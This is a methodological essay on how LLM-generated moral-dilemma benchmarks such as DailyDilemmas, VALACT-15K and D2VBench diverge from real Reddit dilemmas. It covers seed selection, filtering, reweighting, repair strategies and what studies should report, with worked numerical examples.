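Choosing disputed actions as seeds already changes the mix of topics, because an area of life where people mostly agree on the rules supplies few seeds, even if it causes many dilemmas.

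The second step gives GPT-4 much more freedom. The seed about disliked food mentions no host, friend or effort. GPT-4 added all three, and with them the relationship and the conflict between values. In another published example, GPT-4 turned the seed "staying at a stable job" into a story about an employee who learns that their pharmaceutical company is hiding a drug's harmful side effects. It turned a seed about calling ahead to book a restaurant into a dilemma about lying to get a better table. Both dilemmas are about honesty, though neither seed mentions a lie or a secret. These examples show that a dilemma can start from a real seed and still be about something else. They don't establish a tendency, because Chiu and colleagues show only five pairs of seeds and dilemmas, and the other three dilemmas stay closer to their seeds.

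GPT-4 also ran at temperature 0, which makes a model pick the most likely next word each time. Higher temperatures sometimes broke the output format. The low setting probably reduces variety in details the seeds don't specify. Suppose that for a hundred similar seeds about work, GPT-4 assigns the highest probability to a manager as the opponent, a somewhat lower one to a colleague and the lowest to a client. All three would appear at a higher temperature, but at temperature 0 the manager could appear in all hundred dilemmas, leaving the cells for colleagues and clients empty.

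The value tags have a different problem, which is that they come partly from the invented consequences. Health workers enter the dinner dilemma only because the guest gets food poisoning in one of the stories, yet GPT-4 listed their professionalism and responsibility among the values for eating the dish. Someone who read only the three-sentence dilemma would be unlikely to choose either. The full list of values also includes guilt, deceit and despair, perhaps because the stories are about harm. It even includes "partner" and "girlfriend", which aren't values.

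Truthfulness accounts for more than half of the tags that match one of Aristotle's virtues. Chiu and colleagues suggest that this reflects GPT-4's training to be honest and trustworthy. That may be right, but the share alone isn't enough to confirm it. The seeds might have involved honesty unusually often, or GPT-4 might have written a normal mix of dilemmas and then overused "truthfulness" when tagging them. Overuse in tagging is plausible, since the models that Russo and colleagues studied relied on a much narrower range of values than people did when explaining verdicts on the same posts.

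### From 50,000 dilemmas to 1,360

GPT-4 wrote over 50,000 dilemmas. Chiu and colleagues first dropped every value that appeared in fewer than 100 of them (about 0.2%), which left 301 values.

A value can miss the cutoff because it is rare or because GPT-4 used several names for it. The final list contains both "judgement" and "judgment", and both "dependence" and "dependency", so variants were evidently counted separately. If GPT-4 had used three names for the duty to care for one's parents, each in 60 dilemmas, all three would have missed the cutoff even though the duty came up in 180 dilemmas.

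The researchers then used a topic model to sort the dilemmas into 17 topics and drew 80 from each, for a total of 1,360. Each topic therefore makes up 5.9% of the released set, whether it is family, friends, crime and addiction, or wildlife and the environment.

These shares depend only on the sampling rule. They would be the same whether GPT-4 had written 20,000 family dilemmas or 200, so comparing them with the frequencies in a real set doesn't show what GPT-4 tends to write. In the running example with five domains, sampling evenly would give each domain 20%. The real shares are 40%, 25%, 15%, 12% and 8%, so the total variation distance would be 0.25 for any generator. The generated set was 0.35 from the real one before balancing. Balancing it would cut the distance by 0.10 without changing how often the generator writes about families.

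Balancing topics also changes how often each value appears, because different topics involve different values. Chiu and colleagues note that authority matters more in workplaces and schools. These are two of the 17 topics, so together they make up 11.8% of the released dilemmas, whatever their share of the original 50,000. Authority becomes more or less common depending on whether balancing raised or lowered that share.

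Anyone who tests models on the released set still has good reason to compare it with forum posts, because the value profile depends on the mix of dilemmas the models are tested on. But the comparison can't show which differences come from GPT-4. To find that out, a researcher needs to use the 50,000 dilemmas from before the sampling or compare dilemmas within one topic at a time. If the draw within each topic was random, the 80 workplace dilemmas should reflect how GPT-4 writes about workplaces. The sample is small, though, so for a value at stake in 20% of those dilemmas, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points.

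### The check against Reddit

To test whether the dilemmas resemble real ones, Chiu and colleagues took 30 early-2024 posts from a forum that collects the most controversial "Am I the Asshole?" posts. They used an embedding model to find the three dilemmas nearest to each post. They then judged the 90 pairs themselves and classified about half of the dilemmas as similar, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.526.

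The standard for similarity was low. A dilemma passed if it met any one of four criteria:

- it had a similar situation or conflict
- it covered at least one of several conflicts in the post
- it described something the poster might face later
- it told a similar story from another person's side

In one post, a father of two small children writes that his wife wants him to give up his regular game of Dungeons & Dragons. Both raters accepted a dilemma about a video gamer whose new partner feels neglected. The conflicts are much the same, but a scheme with a detailed list of relationships would put them in different cells because one involves a wife and the other a new partner.

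Chiu and colleagues also report a precision of 81.8% and a recall of 90.0%. If these figures compare the two raters, they and the kappa are consistent with one rater finding a similar dilemma for 20 of the 30 posts and the other for 22, with 18 posts in common. Neither rater would then have found a match among the three nearest dilemmas for six posts, or 20%. With only 30 posts, the 95% interval for that percentage is about 10% to 37%.

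The researchers also took five posts with closely matching dilemmas and searched the comments for the values GPT-4 had named, counting synonyms and related words. On average, they found 60% of the values. It's hard to tell whether that is a lot, since words like "respect" and "honest" might appear under almost any post on the forum. Searching the comments on five unrelated posts for the same values would have provided a baseline.

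Both checks start from real posts and look for something similar in the generated set, so they can reveal situations the generator misses but not ones it writes about too often. If a developer doubled DailyDilemmas by adding 1,360 dilemmas about whistleblowing, every real post would keep its matches or gain a closer one, and the set would do at least as well on the first check. But whistleblowing would make up at least half of the set. If it made up 1% of real dilemmas, the total variation distance would be at least 0.49.

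Searching for the real posts nearest to each generated dilemma would reveal situations that seldom occur in life. Even combined with the reverse search, from real posts to generated dilemmas, it wouldn't measure what share of each set a kind of dilemma makes up, because a single real post about whistleblowing can match a thousand generated dilemmas.

In a later study, *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested the advice that models give on dilemmas about five moral foundations. They took the dilemmas about care, fairness and loyalty from DailyDilemmas and those about authority and purity from real posts on two Reddit advice forums. If a model gives less weight to authority than to care, the reason could therefore be its values or the difference between real and generated situations. Using real posts for all five foundations would have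 avoided this ambiguity.

### How much of the source later sets keep

Later datasets vary in how much real material they use, from complete posts to none. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses whole Reddit posts for its dataset, VALACT-15K. DAISY, the dataset behind *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, consists of existing scenarios that GPT-4o rewrote. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) uses as seeds the names of values that Anthropic's Claude models expressed in real conversations. *D2VBench* starts from values that experts defined.

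| Set | Seeds | What survives of the seed | What determines the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALACT-15K | 3,000 Reddit posts | The whole situation | 600 posts per domain, equal use of ten values |
| DAISY | 1,194 scenarios from six datasets | The core situation, reworded | GPT-4o's choice of values, then extra dilemmas for rare ones |
| DailyDilemmas | One-line actions | The action, sometimes loosely | 80 dilemmas per topic |
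| Zhang, Sleight and colleagues | 3,307 values from chatbot traffic | Two values | Random pairing |
| *D2VBench* | 158 values from experts | One value | The number of values in each category |

For VALACT-15K, Huang and colleagues collected posts about work, money, education, relationships and ethics. Three language models voted on which posts had enough detail to allow several plausible actions. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 then each wrote ten actions for every remaining post, one for each of Schwartz's ten values. The researchers sorted each post's 20 actions into five questions with four options each, for 15,000 questions in total.

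The situations and relationships in VALACT-15K are real, but the shares of domains and values are artificial. Each domain supplies 20% of the posts, and each value 10% of the actions, even in posts where nobody would think of tradition or power. To learn which values conflict in these posts, a researcher has to label the posts and ignore the actions. When Huang and colleagues plotted the value choices of ten models, relationships and ethics formed one cluster and the other three domains formed another, so a set with more relationship posts would produce a different average profile.

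Model-written options may also influence choices, even when the situation is real. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added two alternatives to each of 307 two-option dilemmas, about half of them based on film plots. People wrote the alternatives for 164 dilemmas and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. On average, 15 models chose one of the alternatives 41.0% of the time when people had written them and 82.0% when GPT-5 had. Human participants chose them at almost the same rate in both cases, 60.4% and 62.2%. The two sets contained different dilemmas, so authorship may not fully explain the models' results, but the similar human rates suggest that the dilemmas weren't very different. A dataset that mixed human-written and model-written options could produce a preference unrelated to values. VALACT-15K avoids this problem because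 language models wrote all its options.

DAISY preserves less of its source material, and some of that material wasn't real. Its 1,194 base scenarios include posts from an advice forum, survey questions, and dilemmas that a language model wrote for AI systems. GPT-4o rewrote them all as casual messages from someone who wants advice. In the prompt's example, an AI system's prediction that a corn crop will fail becomes a message from someone who has heard that local farmers might lose their corn and wonders whether to warn the stores. The message sounds real, but nobody sent it, so its casual style isn't evidence that people ask chatbots about crop failures.

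GPT-4o wrote up to three versions of each scenario, each with a different one of Schwartz's values as the motive. In the first round, it chose the values itself and heavily favoured benevolence and security. In the second, the researchers went through all the scenarios again for the neglected values and let GPT-4o decline when a value didn't fit. Benevolence (950) and security (902) still account for more than a third of the 4,941 dilemmas, while tradition accounts for 222. Labelling the 1,194 original scenarios with the same ten values would show whether the early imbalance came from the scenarios or from GPT-4o's tendency to choose certain values.

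Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated dilemmas from a list of 3,307 values found in real conversations, but they kept only the names of the values. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write a request for each pair that sets the two values against each other. The request that sets task adherence against business optimization comes from a user who has a board meeting in 30 minutes and wants a paragraph saying, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. Because the pairing is random, each value appears in about 91 pairs on average, however often Claude expressed it in the conversations. The values are also ones that Claude expressed in its answers, which may differ from the ones at stake for the users.

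This design suits its purpose of finding situations that AI companies' rules for their models don't cover. A developer who wanted a realistic mix of conflicts could use the same seeds but draw each pair of values as often as the two conflict in real requests. That would require labels for those requests.

*D2VBench* uses no real seeds. For each of its 158 values, language models wrote as many simple scenarios as possible, then turned them into dilemmas from the point of view of one of the people involved. *D2VBench* describes its 10,000 dilemmas as evenly spread over the 158 values, but 58.7% of them fall under social order, one of the three top categories. Both can be true because a category with more values gets more dilemmas. With an even spread of about 63 dilemmas per value, human rights, which has 1,235 dilemmas, would contain about 20 values, and health, which has 188, would contain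 three. The shares therefore depend on how finely the experts divided each category.

Human annotators also changed the dilemmas in *D2VBench* after models had written them. In a dilemma about a pesticide dealer whose products pollute a river, they added a government ban, a father who accuses the dealer of betraying family tradition, and rivals who threaten a boycott. The father adds tradition and family to a conflict between the environment and business. Human editing can therefore move a set of dilemmas away from real frequencies, as a model can, especially when the editors' task is to make every dilemma more complicated.

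### What common filters do to the mix

Most pipelines discard some of what the generator writes. A filter leaves the shares unchanged only if it removes the same fraction of every category. If category *i* has share $q_i$ in the raw output and the filter keeps a fraction $s_i$ of its dilemmas, its new share is

$$q_i' = \frac{q_i\,s_i}{\sum_j q_j\,s_j}$$

In DailyDilemmas, a topic with 8,000 raw dilemmas would have kept 1% of them and a topic with 400 would have kept 20%.

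Removing near-duplicates can also make common dilemmas look rarer than they are. Suppose 50 of 100 raw dilemmas are variations on ten family quarrels, and the other 50 are all different and unrelated to family. After deduplication, ten of the remaining 60 dilemmas are about family, so their share falls from 50% to 17%. The smaller set is more varied, but it understates how often people face similar dilemmas. If hundreds of people on a forum argue about wedding guest lists, keeping the repeats gives a truer picture of how common those arguments are.

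Quality filters can also remove more dilemmas from some categories than from others. Generated dilemmas had to pass a logic check to be included in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. Of these, 77.7% passed, and another 15.4% were rejected because the person could fulfil both duties at once. Removing them makes sense, but if such false conflicts are most common in dilemmas about scheduling family visits, for example, the filter will remove a disproportionate number of family dilemmas. Refusals can have a similar effect. Many of the value pairs that Zhang, Sleight and colleagues used led to sensitive topics, where the generators often refused to write anything usable, so those topics are probably underrepresented.

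Some researchers keep only dilemmas that divide opinion. Naphade and colleagues had three language models judge each generated dilemma and kept those on which the models' answers differed enough. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues applied a similar filter to the answers of 12 models. Three judge models checked answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published rules. At least one answer broke or possibly broke the rules for 23.9% of a random sample of the generated requests, compared with 82.1% of the requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. The filter is a good way to find problems, but the 82.1% figure greatly overstates how often they occur.

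A researcher who compares such a set with real posts should either use the unfiltered dilemmas or apply the same filter to the posts. Otherwise, part of the gap will come from comparing disputed cases with ordinary ones.

### Finding the step that causes the gap

To find which part of the pipeline to change, a researcher can label samples from four points with the same scheme: the real posts, the chosen seeds, the raw output and the filtered set. The distance between the finished set and real posts doesn't show this on its own. In this invented example, the filtered set is the running example's generated set.

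| Domain | Real posts | Chosen seeds | Raw output | Filtered set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 40% | 36% | 18% | 20% |
| Romance | 25% | 22% | 9% | 10% |
| Friends | 15% | 16% | 13% | 15% |
| Work | 12% | 16% | 48% | 40% |
| Strangers | 8% | 10% | 12% | 15% |
| Distance from previous column | | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Distance from real posts | | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Most of the gap appears when the model writes the dilemmas. The existing seeds are already close to the real posts, so better seeds would hardly help. A different prompt or model might. The filter slightly reduces the gap by removing some of the excess dilemmas about work. The three distances add up to 0.49, more than the 0.35 between the real posts and the filtered set, because one step can undo part of another. A pipeline could end up close to the real posts because two large distortions happened to cancel out, and the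 gap could return if the developer changed the model.

The researcher can learn more about the writing step by tracing each dilemma back to its seed. Suppose the model wrote one dilemma from each of 1,000 seeds. A table with the seed's domain in the rows and the dilemma's domain in the columns might show that 200 of the 360 family seeds and 130 of the 220 romance seeds turned into work dilemmas, while only 10 of the 160 work seeds became anything else. The researcher could then read those 330 dilemmas to see how they moved away from their seeds' domains. The table can also show changes that don't affect the distance. If 100 family seeds became work dilemmas and 100 work seeds became family dilemmas, each domain's share would stay the same, although a fifth of the dilemmas would no longer match their seeds.

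Short seeds are hard to label. "Eating food you don't like" has no relationship and hardly any domain, so labellers should be able to mark either as "unspecified". The share of unspecified labels shows how much the generator has to fill in. If 70% of the seeds specify no relationship, the model will have supplied most of the relationships in the finished set. Labellers are also likely to make different mistakes on one-line seeds than on long posts, so the hand-labelled sample should include items from all four points.

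If the writing step is at fault, two small experiments can narrow down the cause. In the first, the researcher gives the same 500 seeds to a second model to see whether it also drifts towards work. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues noticed that their three generators, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, favoured different topics, and they used all three for variety. Combining models dilutes the biases of each one but leaves any that they share. In the second experiment, the researcher could have a model generate one set of dilemmas from 500 full forum posts and another from one-line summaries of the same posts, then label both sets. If the full posts keep the category shares close to the originals and the summaries don't, the seeds were too short.

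None of the sets described here has labels for all four points, though developers usually have the material needed to add them. If they published the seed for each dilemma, along with the raw output, others could run the test. For DailyDilemmas, the number of raw dilemmas in each of the 17 topics would alone show how uneven GPT-4's output was.

### Generating dilemmas or using real posts

An alternative to the designs that keep the most real material is to use the posts themselves. Chen and colleagues did this with thousands of posts, as did van Nuenen and Sachdeva.

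Chiu and colleagues argue for generating dilemmas mainly on privacy grounds. People who post about an affair or a family illness on Reddit may not expect researchers to copy their stories into a permanent test set. DailyDilemmas also relies on Reddit for its seeds, but a one-line action reveals very little about anyone, so its privacy advantage is real. As a compromise, Huang and colleagues' VALACT-15K contains links to the posts instead of their text, so a post drops out of the test if someone deletes it. This protects the writer, but the set will shrink over time, and probably not at random, since people may be more likely to delete their most personal stories.

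Volume is a weak argument for generating common kinds of dilemma, because real posts about them are plentiful. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated over 410,000 requests, but Yudkin and colleagues had 369,161 usable posts from a single forum. Real posts become scarce for rare combinations. In a collection of that size, a cell with a share of 0.1% would contain about 370 posts, and one with a share of 0.001% would contain about four. Generating makes sense for the second cell but is hard to justify on grounds of volume for the first.

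The strongest reason to generate dilemmas is that researchers can control the details. To test whether a model treats a friend's crime differently from a stranger's, a researcher needs stories that are identical except for the relationship, and no forum supplies those. Matching how often each type of dilemma occurs in real life matters less in such an experiment, because the researcher is comparing matched versions of a story rather than estimating an average over everyday life.

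Real posts also need preparation before a model can choose between two actions. The writer may ramble, leave out the other side's reasons or describe something they have already done. A language model can extract the options, as in the collection that Chen and colleagues used, but it may tidy up the conflict or replace it with a simpler one. Labelling a sample of posts before and after extraction would show whether the values changed.

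Models may also have seen old posts, along with the forum's verdicts, during training. Generated dilemmas are new at first, but popular test sets soon appear online too. DailyDilemmas has been public since 2024, so newer models may well have trained on it.

A random sample of recent real posts is the better starting point for estimating how a model handles the dilemmas people commonly face. A language model is then used only to remove personal details and write out the options, so researchers can compare each edited post with its original. If a model instead invents the situation from a single line, researchers can find problems only by comparing whole sets of generated and real dilemmas.

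## What to do with a measured gap

A gap between a generated set and a real one changes a model's value profile only if the model behaves differently across the categories whose shares differ. Suppose a model sides with loyalty over honesty in 70% of dilemmas with family, partners and friends, and in 30% of all others. In the running example, dilemmas with these close people make up 45% of the generated set and 80% of the real one. The model's overall preference for loyalty is therefore

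$$0.45 \times 70\% + 0.55 \times 30\% = 48\%$$

in the generated set and

$$0.80 \times 70\% + 0.20 \times 30\% = 62\%$$

in the real one. A researcher with only the generated set would report a slight preference for honesty, when the model clearly prefers loyalty in the dilemmas people actually have.

### When the mix changes a conclusion

If $r_i$ is the model's rate of choosing loyalty in category *i*, the two averages differ by

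$$\sum_i (p_i - q_i)\,r_i$$

Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, calls this kind of term a composition effect. It is zero when the model behaves the same way in every category, because the differences in share add up to zero. A category with equal shares in both sets contributes nothing, so the model's behaviour towards friends doesn't affect the gap here.

This effect is the largest that a total variation distance of 0.35 allows, since 0.35 × 40 is 14 points. The same distance would produce a difference of only 3 points if the model instead chose loyalty in 70% of family and work dilemmas and in 30% of those about romance and strangers, because the shortage of family dilemmas and the surplus of work dilemmas would nearly cancel out.

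The mix of categories can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a second model chooses loyalty 55% of the time with close people and 50% of the time otherwise. It looks more loyal than the first model on the generated set, by 52% to 48%, but less loyal on the real one, by 54% to 62%. This can happen only if the distance between the sets, multiplied by the spread of the models' differences across categories, exceeds the original gap between the models. Here the first model is 15 points more loyal with close people and 20 points less loyal otherwise, a spread of 35 points. Multiplying that spread by the distance of 0.35 gives about 12 points, which exceeds the original gap of 4.

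Li proves a similar rule for two chatbots that receive different mixes of requests. The rule assumes that a model behaves uniformly within each category, so Li recommends repeating the check with several ways of categorizing the requests.

A 40-point difference would be large for actual models. Sauter and Schirmer found that most changes of context moved models' choices by 5 to 15 points. With a spread of 15 points, a distance of 0.35 could shift an average by about 5 points at most. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, the models said they would report a crime more than 90% of the time on average, so the mix of relationships could have only a limited effect on that average. It could have a much larger effect on their predictions of whether people would report the crime, which averaged around 50%.

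Close rankings are the most likely to change when the mix of dilemmas changes. Chen and colleagues found that growth ranked above connection in every forum, so that order should hold under most changes to the mix. But none of their three models showed a significant difference between growth and achievement, so a modest change in the mix could affect which of the two ranks higher.

A ranking of models sometimes barely changes even when the mix of conversations is very different. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) compared how often models misbehaved in ordinary WildChat conversations with their scores on Petri, a tool that generates conversations meant to provoke serious misbehaviour. Among the 11 models tested both ways, the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs.

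Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also governs behaviour in serious situations, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common, minor failures. They don't know which is right. If the second is, the agreement is weak evidence of how models behave in serious situations. A value profile may also be less stable than a ranking by overall misbehaviour, since a model that favours loyalty at home can easily favour honesty at work.

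### Reweighting and its cost

The cheapest repair is to leave the dilemmas alone and count some more than others. Each dilemma in category *i* gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

In the running example, each generated dilemma with a close person gets a weight of 80/45, or 1.78, and each of the others gets a weight of 20/55, or 0.36. The weighted average is 62%, the same as in the real set, and the researcher doesn't have to run the model again.

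The price is precision. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of equally weighted dilemmas that would be about as informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\sum_i p_i^2/q_i}$$

For 1,000 generated dilemmas, the effective number is about 669, and the margin of error on the 62% grows from roughly 3.0 percentage points to 3.7. Using a separate weight for each of the five domains would reduce the effective number to about 605 without changing the result, because this model's behaviour differs only between close people and everyone else.

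Finer categories can correct more of the gap but produce more extreme weights. If a category makes up 2% of the real set and 0.2% of the generated one, two generated dilemmas out of 1,000 have to count as 20. A researcher can cap the weights to avoid this, but that leaves part of the gap in place.

Reweighting can't correct for missing cells, but the share of real dilemmas in those cells limits how much they could change the result. Suppose 15% of real dilemmas fall in missing cells, and the model chooses loyalty in 62% of the rest after reweighting. The overall figure would be 53% if the model never chose loyalty in the missing cells and 68% if it always did. The model chooses loyalty more than half the time in either case, but the exact rate remains uncertain.

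Differences within a cell are harder to notice. Suppose the generated family dilemmas are about surprise parties, while many of the real ones are about debt or illness. Suppose also that the model chooses loyalty in only 50% of the real family dilemmas. Its true average on the real mix is then 54%. The unweighted generated set gives 48%, 6 points too low, and the weighted set gives 62%, 8 points too high. Weighting has made the estimate worse because it gives more influence to unrepresentative family dilemmas.

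Survey researchers have long dealt with this problem. Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018) tested many ways of weighting online surveys that people had chosen to join. The average error across 24 questions was 8.4 percentage points before weighting, and no method reduced it below 6. The choice of variables mattered more than the statistical method. For dilemmas, this suggests that adding a category for stakes could help more than using a more complex weighting formula. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) adds that methods for making such samples representative assume accurate answers. Weights for dilemmas similarly depend on accurate labels.

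Researchers can also calculate weights without categories. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) proposes estimating a model's score on a new coding test by reweighting its results on an old one, using weights from statistical models of the two sets of prompts. This could pick up differences that a list of categories misses, but it can't make up for situations missing from the old set.

### Changing the set itself

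The alternatives to reweighting all change which dilemmas are in the set.

| Repair | Effect in the running example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reweight | 1,000 dilemmas count as 605 to 669 | Missing cells stay missing |
| Sample to target shares | At most 400 of the 1,000 remain | Wastes dilemmas, and missing cells stay missing |
| Generate to fill cells | 2,333 new dilemmas if the old ones all stay | New dilemmas may share the old ones' faults |
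| Add real dilemmas | 350 real ones replace 350 generated ones | Source and category become entangled |

Sampling to target shares means drawing a subset whose mix matches the real one. In the running example, romance limits the subset's size because the generated set has only 100 romance dilemmas. These have to make up 25% of the subset, so it can contain at most 400 dilemmas. Reweighting makes better use of a small set. Sampling is more attractive when the generator has already produced a large surplus, and it leaves a set that other people can use without applying weights.

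*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* demonstrates this with ordinary test questions. It built an English-language test for a hypothetical legal chatbot by selecting law questions that required reasoning and a free-form answer. Qwen3-30B did best on this test, whereas Qwen3-Next-80B had led on a general mix of questions. Such a test is useful only if its target is explicit, because a different description of the chatbot's work could favour a different model.

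Generating new dilemmas is the only repair that can fill a missing cell without real material. It works best when the cell was empty because nobody had asked for that situation. If the developer keeps all 400 work dilemmas and wants them to make up 12% of the set, the total must grow to 3,333. Replacing surplus dilemmas takes much less work, since 350 replacements are enough to match the domains.

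More output from the same generator won't necessarily be more realistic. In the Pew Research Center study, increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 people reduced the average error by only 0.2 points with raking, a common method that adjusts the weights to match known totals one variable at a time. A developer who wants better family dilemmas should start from real posts about families instead of reusing the old prompt.

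Rewriting can repair some differences in wording. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) rewrote test prompts to look more like real use and checked them with a simple classifier. The share classified as resembling real use rose from 14.8% to 26.4%, compared with 15.1% after random rewriting. Nearly three-quarters of the prompts still didn't pass as real after the targeted rewriting.

Adding real dilemmas brings in details that a generator might never produce. Developers could start with the 5,728 dilemmas that Chen and colleagues have published with value labels. Putting the same proportion of real posts into every domain avoids confusing the effect of the domain with the effect of real writing. Suppose a developer instead replaces the 350 surplus dilemmas in the running example with real posts about family and romance. Half of the family dilemmas and 60% of the romance dilemmas would then be real,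 while all the work dilemmas would still be generated. If the model behaved differently on romance and work, the cause could be the domain or whether the dilemmas were real.

### Testing a repair

Reweighting by domain makes the distance between the domain shares zero by construction, so a zero distance can't show that the reweighting worked. A fair test uses labels and dilemmas that were not used for the reweighting.

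1. Split the real set at random, keeping each author's posts together. Use one half to calculate the weights or targets, and keep the other for testing.
2. Compare the repaired set with the test half on labels that the repair ignored, such as relationships, stakes or length.
3. Predict the model's choices on the test half from the repaired set, then run the model on the test half and compare.

The second step can show that closing one gap has widened another. Suppose 16% of generated dilemmas and 14% of real ones involve a parent, and that all of these are family dilemmas. Doubling the weight of the generated family dilemmas to match the domains raises the share with a parent to 32%, so the gap grows from 2 percentage points to 18.

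The third step is the most important because it tests the result the researcher wants to report. The researcher should also make a prediction from the unrepaired set, as a baseline. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used a test of this kind at OpenAI. They took conversations with earlier models, had a newer model write the next reply, and used the results to predict how often it would misbehave after release. For GPT-5.4, they compared these predictions with the assumption that every kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as before. The simulation was closer for 11 of 20 kinds but no better on average. Its advantage was clearer where the rates changed substantially.

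### Should generated sets match real frequencies?

The best evidence for matching comes from the same experiments. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Predictions from prompts that had previously provoked misbehaviour were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. Those prompts also came from real users, so they predicted poorly because they were a selection of difficult cases that didn't represent ordinary use, not because their wording was artificial.

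The match also has to be recent. When Williams and colleagues replaced recent conversations with WildChat's older ones, their predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average instead of 1.75. Sheahan and Carroll found the largest errors for tool-use tasks, which are scarce in WildChat. A dilemma test based on old forum posts might similarly miss conflicts that people have only recently begun to bring to chatbots.

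A new model can change the mix of requests that generated dilemmas are supposed to match. Li gives a hypothetical example of two chatbots that help people write emails. Both succeed on 90% of routine requests, but the better one succeeds on 70% of difficult requests and the other on 30%. The better chatbot's excellent first replies encourage users to bring it harder problems, so its success rate over two rounds is 81%, compared with 87% for the other. A chatbot that is good at family conflicts could likewise attract more of them, so dilemmas that match last year's requests won't necessarily match next year's.

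Matching real frequencies leaves too few examples of rare dilemmas to tell which value the model prefers. If a pair of values conflicts in 0.5% of real dilemmas, a matched set of 1,000 has about five examples of that conflict. Spreading the set evenly over the 45 pairs of Schwartz's ten values would give about 22 for each pair. The dilemmas in *D2VBench* are also meant to cover a broad range, and are generated from a list of values, although the categories differ widely in size. The winning rate used by Chen and colleagues serves a similar purpose by counting each pair of values equally, however often it comes up.

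A test set meant to find serious failures needs to deliberately over-represent the dilemmas where they occur. Suppose one real dilemma in 1,000 is about whether to keep a friend's suicidal thoughts secret, and a model gives dangerous advice in 5% of such cases. A test set of 1,000 dilemmas that matches the real distribution would probably reveal no failures, while one with 200 of these dilemmas would reveal about ten. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has the same limitation, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest oversampling risky cases and correcting for it afterwards. In the example, the correction multiplies the 5% failure rate by the dilemma's real share of 0.1%, which gives five failures per 100,000 dilemmas.

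A claim about typical use needs the real mix of dilemmas, while a comparison of values or a search for dangerous advice needs enough examples of each kind. A researcher can do both by designing for coverage and weighting the results later. A set of 1,000 dilemmas, with 200 in each of the five domains, would have an effective sample size of about 752 after weighting to the real shares, which is better than the running example's generated set with five weights. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* similarly recommends using generated questions to check coverage and collecting 50 to 100 real ones to test robustness. In its tests with student questions, a slower search system looked better on generated questions alone but was no more accurate on real ones. For dilemmas, 100 real examples would be enough to expose an obvious mismatch but too few for precise weights, since a 20% share would have a margin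 of error of about 8 percentage points.

Researchers can also reasonably weight dilemmas by more than frequency, for example by how much harm a bad answer does. Suppose quarrels over guest lists make up 20% of real dilemmas and concealed medical errors 0.5%. Weighted by frequency alone, the quarrels count 40 times as much. If a researcher judges that a bad answer about a medical error does 100 times as much harm, and multiplies frequency by harm, the medical errors count 2.5 times as much as the quarrels. If the researcher instead judges the harm to be 20 times as great, the quarrels count twice as much as the medical errors.

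Weighting dilemmas by their stakes suits a question about expected harm, but it requires a judgment about how much each stake matters, which no set of labels can supply. The fraud cases in *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* range from padding an expense claim by $20 to padding a budget by $20,000. If the weights were proportional to money, the $20,000 fraud would count as much as a thousand $20 frauds, and few people would accept that as a measure of moral importance. A researcher who weights by stakes should publish the scale, try at least one other, and also report the result by frequency alone.

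### What a study should report

A reader needs the following to judge a gap and its effect on a value profile:

1. The source of the real set, the dates of its dilemmas, and the filters. For the generated set, the model, the prompt, the seeds and the date.
2. The classification scheme with its definitions and version number, and whether the researchers froze it before labelling.
3. The labeller, and its error rates in each set separately, with the number of hand-labelled dilemmas behind them.
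4. The noise floor for these sample sizes, allowing for dilemmas that share a seed or an author.
5. The distance at several levels of detail, for each list and for their combinations, along with the table of shares.
6. The missing share of the real set, how much of it chance would explain, and the cells that a person has checked.
7. Any repair, with its weights, the effective number of dilemmas, and the results on the real dilemmas kept for testing.
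8. The model's choices under both mixes, with confidence intervals, and its rate in each category. In the running example, that means reporting 48% and 62% together with the rates of 70% and 30%, so that someone whose users bring a different mix of dilemmas can calculate the figure for them.
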